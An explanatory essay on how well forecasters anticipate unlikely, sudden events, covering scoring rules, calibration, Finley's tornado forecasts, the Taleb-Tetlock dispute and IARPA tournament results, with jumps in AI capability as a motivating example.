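# How well forecasters anticipate unlikely, sudden events, and what that means for jumps in AI capability

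## Unlikely events, sudden breaks and how forecasts are judged

Probability forecasting means putting a number on the chance that an event will happen by a particular date. Intelligence agencies, investors and researchers use these numbers to decide what to prepare for. Forecasters have a long record on questions that could plausibly go either way, but much less of one on events they consider unlikely, even though a wrong number there can have serious consequences.

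One such event concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Specialists in the field had said 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

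That miss alone proves little, because about one in 43 events given a sound 2.3% forecast should still happen, and the Olympiad result may have been one of them. But the result was 3.7 times as probable under the specialists' 8.6% forecast as under the superforecasters' 2.3%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now lean towards the specialists on this question, though not overwhelmingly. There is also a selection problem, since people talk about the 2.3% forecast because it went wrong. The same tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes when the Institute reviewed them, and judging the forecasters requires looking at the forecasts that nobody talks about as well.

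### What people mean by a surprise

A low-probability discontinuity is a sudden break from the status quo or a trend, one that most forecasters had given less than about a 10% chance. People also call such events shocks, surprises or "black swans", and these words cover at least three situations that need different treatment.

A coup is unlikely in any one country and year, but coups as a class are familiar, and historians can count them to get a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. Even a rare event can be given a good probability. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the example of the UK national lottery, where anyone could calculate that a given set of numbers had one chance in 13,983,816. Forecasting is harder when the class of past cases is small or out of date. A narrow definition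 shrinks the class, so the number of terrorist attacks worldwide in a year is easier to forecast than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. A broad definition brings in cases that may have little to do with the one being forecast.

A jump off a measured trend is different because it breaks a rate of change. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden advances in past technologies, measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and an invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump measures 95 years. The size of a jump depends on which curve the analyst fits to the old data. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage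 of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it treated growth as linear or exponential. With a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one, it found none.

Some events are missed because nobody had thought to ask about them. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, illustrate this with roulette. American wheels have a pocket marked 00, and European wheels don't. A gambler who has only heard of European wheels doesn't give 00 any probability, not even zero, because she has never thought of it. Her neighbour knows about 00 but wrongly believes that the wheel in front of him is European, so he gives it a probability of zero. A single spin that lands on 00 can show that he was wrong.

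Forecasters can assign a probability to a coup, and to a jump in AI capability if someone fixes the measure and the threshold in advance ("will the figure pass 800 by 2030?"). They can't do this for a development nobody has imagined. A careful forecaster can sensibly reserve a few percent for "something else", but that doesn't warn anyone of a particular event.

Whether an event counts as a black swan depends on who is assessing it. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, puts events that were unknown to the person making the assessment but known to others in a separate category. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, call the COVID-19 pandemic only a "grayish" swan because, although it surprised many people, microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic 20 years earlier. Someone had also imagined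 the Olympiad medal in advance, since the forecasting question about it was written three years earlier. A yes-or-no question cannot settle whether the ability behind the medal jumped or grew steadily.

### Where the probabilities come from

Some risks can be estimated by counting past cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly chance of dying in a flood in the United States at 1 in 8 million. No such count exists for a war with North Korea, so forecasters have to judge how likely it is.

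The oldest method is to ask an expert. Experts often answer in words, which can be misread. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took that to mean better odds. Using numbers removes the ambiguity, but the judgment can still be poor. People tend to treat their own case as special and ignore the base rate. Goodwin and Wright cite interviews in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs rated their chances of success at 70% or better, when as few as 33% of new businesses survived.

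In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions and organisers score them against the outcomes. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the best-known series, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed on hundreds of questions about international affairs. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteers. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes the project's training, which taught forecasters to consider how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances, average several opinions and watch for overconfidence.

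At the end of each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. If their success had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but Mellers and colleagues report that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. So they had real skill, but at a particular kind of question. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the organisers had picked events that looked between 10% and 90% likely in advance.

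The project also combined the crowd's forecasts into one. It averaged them on the scale of log odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against), giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. It then multiplied the result by a factor estimated from past data. For example, if three equally weighted people say 10%, 20% and 30%, their average on this scale corresponds to 18.6%. With a factor of 1.5, the group's forecast becomes 9.8%, lower than any member's. The reasoning is that each person holds only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its average member. Factors above 1 helped in the tournaments, but they also push the forecast for an unlikely event even lower.

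In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 5 cents, one can read the price as a 5% probability. Prices can react quickly to news, but Goodwin and Wright warn that whichever theory is currently popular may influence all the traders.

Statistical models replace judgment with an equation fitted to past data, and the equation can be badly wrong about extremes. Goodwin and Wright repeat Nassim Taleb's example of the Black Monday stock market crash. Many financial models assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, under which a crash like that should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.

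Trend extrapolation, which extends the past rate of change into the future, is simpler and surprisingly hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in its 2022 tournament with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that continued their earlier trends. The rules did well on these questions, but neither could have predicted a sudden break because both assume there won't be one.

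### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 5% of the events she puts at 5% occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can easily have one without the other. For example, suppose three forecasters answer the same 200 questions, each asking whether a certain country will have a coup this year, and ten coups take place.

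| Forecaster | Probability stated | Questions | Coups | Share with a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Ben | 20% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Ben | 1.25% | 160 | 2 | 1.25% |
| Carla | 60% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Carla | 10% | 160 | 2 | 1.25% |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a foreign ministry decide which embassies to prepare, because she looked up the base rate and repeated it 200 times. Ben is calibrated too, and his 40 higher forecasts include eight of the ten coups. A ministry that acted on those 40 would still face 32 false alarms, meaning warnings of events that do not happen. Whether acting on them is worthwhile depends on the burden of responding to a warning and the harm from missing a coup, which forecast accuracy doesn't measure.

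Carla sorts the countries exactly as Ben does, but her probabilities are far too high. This is easier to correct than Anna's problem. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe replacing each probability a forecaster uses with how often the event happened when the forecaster used it, which changes Carla's 60% to 20% and her 10% to 1.25%. They prove that a version of this works as the forecasts come in, using only earlier results. The same correction doesn't help Anna, because she gave every country the same probability, and changing that number would still leave them all in one group.

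Calibration is therefore a weak test of expertise. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 result showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does.

Meteorologists call a forecast like Anna's, which repeats the historical frequency, "climatological" and use it as a benchmark. In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa* (2024), the climatological forecast of rain had excellent calibration but lacked discrimination. The better methods outperformed it mainly by distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

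Discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not, involves a trade-off between hits and false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues give rough figures based on the IARPA tournaments. To catch half of the events that will happen, someone using superforecasters must accept false alarms on about 16% of the events that will not happen, compared with about 31% for someone using ordinary forecasters. These figures apply to questions of middling likelihood, and the advantage may not carry over to rare events.

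### The Brier score and the log score

Scoring rules combine calibration and discrimination in one number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave this a 40% chance scored (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16, because Assad stayed. If he had lost the presidency, the score would have been (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both answers, "falls" and "stays", which doubles these figures to 0.32 and 0.72. The IARPA tournaments used that version, according to AI Impacts'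 *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so comparing published scores requires checking which version each one uses.

Foster and Hart show how the score splits into two parts, one for calibration and one for sorting. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one scores 0. One who says 50% every day scores 0.25. That forecaster is calibrated, since it rains on half of those days, so the whole score comes from failing to sort wet days from dry ones. A third says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. This forecaster sorts the days perfectly, but each probability is off by 25 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.25² = 0.0625.

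The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

The forecaster gave Assad a 60% chance of staying in power, and he stayed, so the log score is ln(0.60) = −0.51. If he had fallen, it would have been ln(0.40) = −0.92. A perfect score is zero. Some papers, such as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), put a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so that lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

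Both are also "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. Plain distance, without the square, lacks this property. Someone who believes 30% and states p then expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, and does best by stating zero. A tournament with that rule would give forecasters an incentive to state zero for every event they thought unlikely.

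Even a proper score is hard to interpret on its own, because some questions are easier than others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of cases. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score, which is a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. If the reference is a 50% forecast, the rain forecaster who gave 75% and 25% has a skill score of (0.25 − 0.0625) / 0.25, or 75%. The reference is usually the base rate, and against that Anna's 200 well-calibrated forecasts have a skill score of exactly zero.

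## Why rare events are hard to score

Anna's 200 coup forecasts covered ten actual coups, which is enough to check her 5% estimate. With rarer events, there are far fewer cases to check a forecast against. Suppose the true chance of some event is 1%, and Dora says 1% while Emil says 0.1%. If a precaution costs $5 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 0.5%, so a government should buy it if it trusts Dora's forecast but not if it trusts Emil's.

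Their Brier scores hardly differ, though. If the true chance is p and a forecaster states s, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

No forecaster can avoid the first part, which here is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Dora's penalty is zero and Emil's is (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, so in the long run she averages 0.009900 and he averages 0.009981.

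Under the log score, Dora's expected lead on each question is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) = 0.014

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The lead comes entirely from the one question in a hundred on which the event happens, where Emil scores 2.3 nats worse than Dora. On the other 99 he scores slightly better than she does.

### How many questions it takes

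Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. If none happens, Emil gets the better score under both rules because he was closer to zero every time, even though Dora's probability was exactly right. If the true chance were 0.1%, as Emil thinks, there would be no events 90% of the time. Seeing no events is therefore only about two and a half times as probable under his forecast as under hers, which is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

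Picking the right forecaster with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever of them is right, takes at least 628 questions. Dora's 1% forecast implies about 6.3 events in a set of that size, and Emil's 0.1% forecast implies about 0.6. The rule is to side with Dora if at least three events happen and with Emil otherwise. This wrongly picks Emil 5% of the time if the true chance is 1%, and wrongly picks Dora 2.6% of the time if it is 0.1%. With fewer questions, at least one of these error rates exceeds 5% for any cutoff.

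The choice of score also affects how often the better forecaster loses. On 628 questions, Dora, the better forecaster, leads on the log score if at least three events happen, but she needs at least four to lead on the Brier score. She therefore loses 5% of the time under the log score and 13% under the Brier score.

The closer two forecasts are, the more questions are needed to tell them apart. By the same standard, distinguishing 1% from 2% takes nearly 1,600 questions, compared with about 240 for 60% and 70%.

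Few question sets contain that many unlikely events, partly because organisers avoid them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and later look up the answers. The team first planned to discard any question with a forecast below 2% or above 98% as trivial, and kept these questions only because there were few among the 1,499. Checking answers by hand is also slow. An expert who did so needed 13 minutes a question, or 136 hours for 628 questions. Nobody can yet score questions that resolve decades from now.

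All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 questions concern ten crises, with ten questions on each, and that all the questions about one crisis turn out the same way. There are then only ten separate chances for something to happen, and even if Dora is right, nothing happens 90% of the time. When the outcomes are only partly linked, statisticians approximate the loss by dividing the number of questions by

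1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 628 questions carry about as much information as 114 independent ones. Restoring the original precision would take 3,454. Bosse and colleagues wanted varied questions for this reason, and their set still had 121 on diplomacy over the war in Gaza.

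### Finley's tornado forecasts

Rare events cause a different problem when people count how often a forecaster is right. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| Finley's forecast | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
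|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy". Someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

The table adds up, and it matches the monthly counts of "tornado" and "no tornado" forecasts behind it, but two of the printed monthly totals are wrong. Finley gave 549 forecasts for one period instead of 540, and Murphy corrected that error but gave 774 for March instead of 771. The observations are less certain. Finley warned that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

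Gilbert proposed a replacement that ignores the easy "no tornado" successes and subtracts the hits expected from guessing. Someone who issued 100 tornado warnings at random would have hit 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes on average. Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from Finley's 28 hits and also from the 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. He then divided the first result by the second, which gave Finley a score of 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216.

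The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random guesser the rest, and asked what share the infallible forecaster must have made to produce Finley's table. That share is the proportion of tornadoes Finley predicted minus the proportion of quiet periods for which he wrongly predicted one: 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Someone who always says "no tornado" scores zero on both measures.

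They disagree about caution, however. Suppose Finley had issued 400 more warnings and caught ten more tornadoes with them.

| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Finley with 400 more warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 83.1% |
| Gilbert | 0.216 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0 | 0.577 |

The extra warnings raise Peirce's measure but sharply lower Gilbert's. Because there are so many quiet periods, 390 more false alarms raise the second term in Peirce's formula by only 0.14, from 0.03 to 0.17, while ten more hits raise the first by 0.20, from 0.55 to 0.75. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's is the only published score that meets their three requirements for forecasts of rare and severe events. Using it is reasonable where a missed event is far worse than a false alarm, but people who hear 500 warnings,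 462 of them false, may stop listening, and warnings of war have the same problem.

Even specialists can misread these measures. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reports an odds ratio of 45 for the same table and says this means the odds that a tornado warning would be correct were 45 to 1. The real odds were 28 to 72. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado after a warning divided by the odds after an all-clear, and it is large because tornadoes after an all-clear were rare.

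### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

Finley got too much credit for days without tornadoes. Public debate tends towards the opposite error, because people usually examine a forecast only after a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, journalists sought out the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

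Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to always predict one. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a forecaster who is scored only when the event happens should always say 100%.

The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity. The researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part forecasters could know beforehand and a larger part nobody could. The "perfect" forecast used all the knowable information. The "unconditional" forecast used none of it and was always the long-run average. The "extremist" forecast was the perfect forecast plus 2.5, which is far too high, since only about one outcome in 160 exceeds 2.5.

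| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best over the highest 5%. Very high outcomes usually occur because the unknowable part happened to be high. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17 and is too high by 1.17. The reversal disappears if the knowable part is large enough, so it is worst in subjects where the available evidence is a poor guide to the outcome. Lerch and colleagues suggest macroeconomics and earthquakes as examples.

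They found a similar reversal in real data, using four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A simple model assumed that the size of economic shocks stays constant, and a more flexible one let it change over time. They scored both with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold (will growth be below 0%, below 0.1%, and so on), so lower is better. For growth in the current quarter, the flexible model scored 0.292 and the simple one 0.330. But when they kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the simple model did slightly better, at 0.654 against 0.659. The simple model's advantage in those quarters was much larger on the log score.

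Even more oddly, when the models were judged only on high-inflation quarters, all four appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. That is hard to believe, and on the full data the flexible model and the simple one both forecast better at the shorter range.

### Economists who called the extremes

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They used forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. Their data covered three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst record overall, according to Denrell (2013) in *“Experts” Who Beat the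 Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

Sung Won Sohn foresaw high inflation when most of his colleagues did not. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare, while people who overreact to a single signal predict them often. Suppose 10 of 100 economists predict a crash every year, and each of the other 90 has a 5% chance of seeing one coming. When a crash arrives, the ten are right, along with four or five of the others, so about 70% of the economists who predicted it are people who predict one every year.

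Denrell's evidence hardly supports his broader claim that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. It consists of two laboratory experiments and one survey over a short period, in which the economists gave single figures rather than probabilities. A forecaster who gives a crash a 10% chance when everyone else says 1% disagrees sharply with the crowd but isn't predicting a crash. Whether she is better than the crowd depends on how often crashes follow when she says 10%.

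In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, then checking what happened in each group. If forecasts of a financial crisis are calibrated, a crisis should follow in about 10% of the years given a 10% chance. Grouping cases by what happened makes even an ideal forecaster look biased. For example, if we look only at days when a shop sold none of an item, its forecasts will seem too high, because no sensible forecast of average sales is below zero.

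Every group has to count, though. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, only for hours when A forecasts at least 20 millimetres of rain. B can't influence which hours the agency checks, but the people who run A can avoid every check by having it forecast 19.9 millimetres whenever it expects more.

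### What weighted scores can fix

A person preparing for floods still has good reason to care more about heavy rain than about drizzle. Multiplying each score by a weight that depends on the outcome would reflect this, but it also brings back the dilemma. Suppose a forecaster believes the outcomes have probability density g(y), and the organisers multiply her score by w(y). She then gets the best expected score by stating a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of g(y). If w is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, she does best by claiming that the outcome is certain to be above the threshold.

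A proper weighted score puts the weight on the thresholds and leaves the outcomes alone. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. The organisers can give weight only to thresholds above 20 millimetres, but they score every day, wet or dry. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of more than 20 millimetres on a day that stays dry still pays 0.3² = 0.09 at that threshold, so crying wolf has a cost.

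In the simulation, putting weight only on the extreme values restored the forecasts' proper order. The perfect forecast scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. In the US data, weighting mostly restored the flexible model's lead. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for single-number forecasts, but Taggart later found one. He splits the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values, and each part still gives forecasters a reason to be honest. In his artificial example, two systems had almost the same total error, but one was clearly better below 10 and the other above it.

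Weighting cannot make up for a shortage of events. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores identify the better of two forecasts, and found that weighted scores had little or no advantage over unweighted ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma partly explains why. When one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test between them compares the probability each assigned to the full data, which is the same comparison the unweighted log score makes.

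In another trial, with 100 observations, extreme values really were common. As the threshold rose, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast that wrongly made extremes rare. If no observation passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability to passing it gets the best score, which is how Emil beat Dora on 100 questions where the event never happened.

Threshold weighting also requires a quantity measured on a scale, such as rainfall, growth or a death toll. A question with only two answers has one threshold, so giving it more weight doesn't change which forecaster scores best.

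### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks yes-or-no questions are the wrong thing to score because they hide the size of the loss. Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance to a pandemic that kills more than a million people. They will get the same score on that question, even if they disagree about how high the toll would be. Suppose one believes that, above a million, doubling the toll makes it four times less likely, while the other believes it becomes only about 2.1 times less likely. The first then expects such a pandemic to kill 2 million people on average, and the second expects 11 million. The second also gives a toll above 100 million about 63 times the probability that the first does.

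The second forecaster expects what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that very large losses are not much rarer than large ones. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" in 2022. They argued that tournaments only appear to measure such tails, and that extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, would be more rigorous. A full answer would be a curve showing the probability of exceeding each size of loss.

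Tetlock's side replies that the aim was to give intelligence agencies better answers to questions that resolve soon, so that analysts could learn from feedback, rather than to measure the risk of extreme events. It adds that small events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, may give early warning of a large war. Its main counter-argument is against Taleb's alternative, which is to take precautions against ruinous risks even if that means many false alarms. Someone can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A government cannot act on every such story, and to choose among them it has to judge how likely they are, whether or not it writes down a number.

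Both sides concede some points. Taleb and his co-authors accept that "there are frivolous risk claims", and limit their case to systemic risks from fat-tailed processes. Tetlock and colleagues see sound statistical reasons to expect that their methods will help less as events become rarer. They write that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle the extreme tail, and that finding out who is calibrated there may take centuries. They also accept that forecasts of extreme losses need whole distributions and other scores, such as the log score, and they mention newer measures of warning skill that statisticians designed for very rare events.

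Figures for questions of middling likelihood show how limited superforecasters' advantage could be. Catching 99% of events means accepting false alarms on 90% of non-events with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary forecasters. The problem is worse for rare events. On the middling questions, superforecasters who catch half of the events raise false alarms on 16% of non-events. Even if that skill carried over to events with a 1% chance, 10,000 questions would yield 50 hits and 1,584 false alarms, so only 3% of the warnings would be right.

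Taleb has the better case about scoring forecasts. A good Brier score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good judgment about rare disasters, and it doesn't account for the size of the losses. But Tetlock's reply about how to act is hard to rebut. Spending $5 billion to prevent a $1 trillion loss is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%, so anyone who decides whether to spend the money is implicitly judging that chance, even if they decline to estimate it.

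### Percentages and odds

Estimating such a chance is difficult partly because people have little feel for very small numbers. Alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of a million when the survey asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage. A drop of that size would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

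The cause is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are in view. A percentage scale suggests answers between 1 and 99, while people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and lightning. The examples printed with the questions may also have contributed. One participant in the discussion suspected that a list of very improbable events lowered the answers more than the odds format did, and proposed swapping the examples to test this.

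In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had affected these participants less than the public, since many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader answered that superforecasters' estimates could fall a thousandfold and still be less affected than the public's, and that such a drop would completely change the conclusion. Both points are fair, and only an experiment on the forecasters themselves could show how much the format changed their answers.

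Waiting for the outcome won't help much in judging which forecast of extinction was better. If extinction does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance and one who gave it a 1 in 50 million chance will differ by only 0.02 nats on the log score.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

A very small probability can also be too small because of a mistake in the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The probability that matters is

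P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about the same. That total is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total cannot fall below the second term, however small the first becomes.

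One in a thousand is probably generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many flawed papers never come to be retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation, and it is sound only if all three hold:

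P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If each has a 99% chance of holding, the argument has a 3% chance of being flawed.

If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion and is wrong, the real probability could be much higher but only slightly lower, because it can't fall below zero. For a forecast near 50%, an error could just as well go in either direction.

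The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), which is usually a guess. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in ten in the example would make the answer a hundred times larger. A flawed argument also doesn't make every event plausible. Miscalculating the odds of winning the UK lottery doesn't raise them to one in a thousand, because the record of past draws limits how far wrong the calculation can be. The correction is largest where there is no such record.

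The possibility that an argument is flawed matters for ordinary forecasts as well as one-in-a-billion ones. Suppose Emil gives an event a 0.1% chance, but there is a 2% chance that he has misunderstood the situation, in which case the event would be 10% likely. His estimate should then be 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.3%. To justify a lower number, he needs a second argument that does not depend on the first. If the report had a second independent argument for its one-in-a-billion figure, also with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be one in a million, and the estimate would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion.

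## Tournaments and prediction markets: how often the unlikely happens

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets have produced the largest collections of scored forecasts, including about a million resolved questions in one 2026 study. Unlikely events happened more often than the probabilities given by volunteers in the IARPA tournament implied, but in political betting markets they have happened less often than prices implied.

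### The IARPA tournament

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, wanted to test whether numerical, scored forecasts could improve on the verbal assessments that intelligence agencies relied on. It wrote the questions and used the Brier score to grade daily forecasts from five university teams. After two years, the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the project's data, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions.

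Most of the questions (227), such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope, had two possible answers. Another 45 had more than two, and the remaining 72 were conditional. For one conditional question, forecasters estimated how likely North Korea was to carry out another nuclear test if a UN committee first added names to a list, and how likely if it did not. The organisers scored only the forecast for the condition that came true. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 at most, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts made many years ahead.

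The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some in each group an hour of training in probability. The table compares people's confidence in the answer they thought most likely with how often that answer was right.

| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
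| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Across all groups, people were on average 65.4% sure of their answers and were right 63.3% of the time. That gap of 2.1 points (3% in the paper's abstract) is small, and an hour of training roughly halved it for people working alone. Subject knowledge seemed to matter less, since people who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated.

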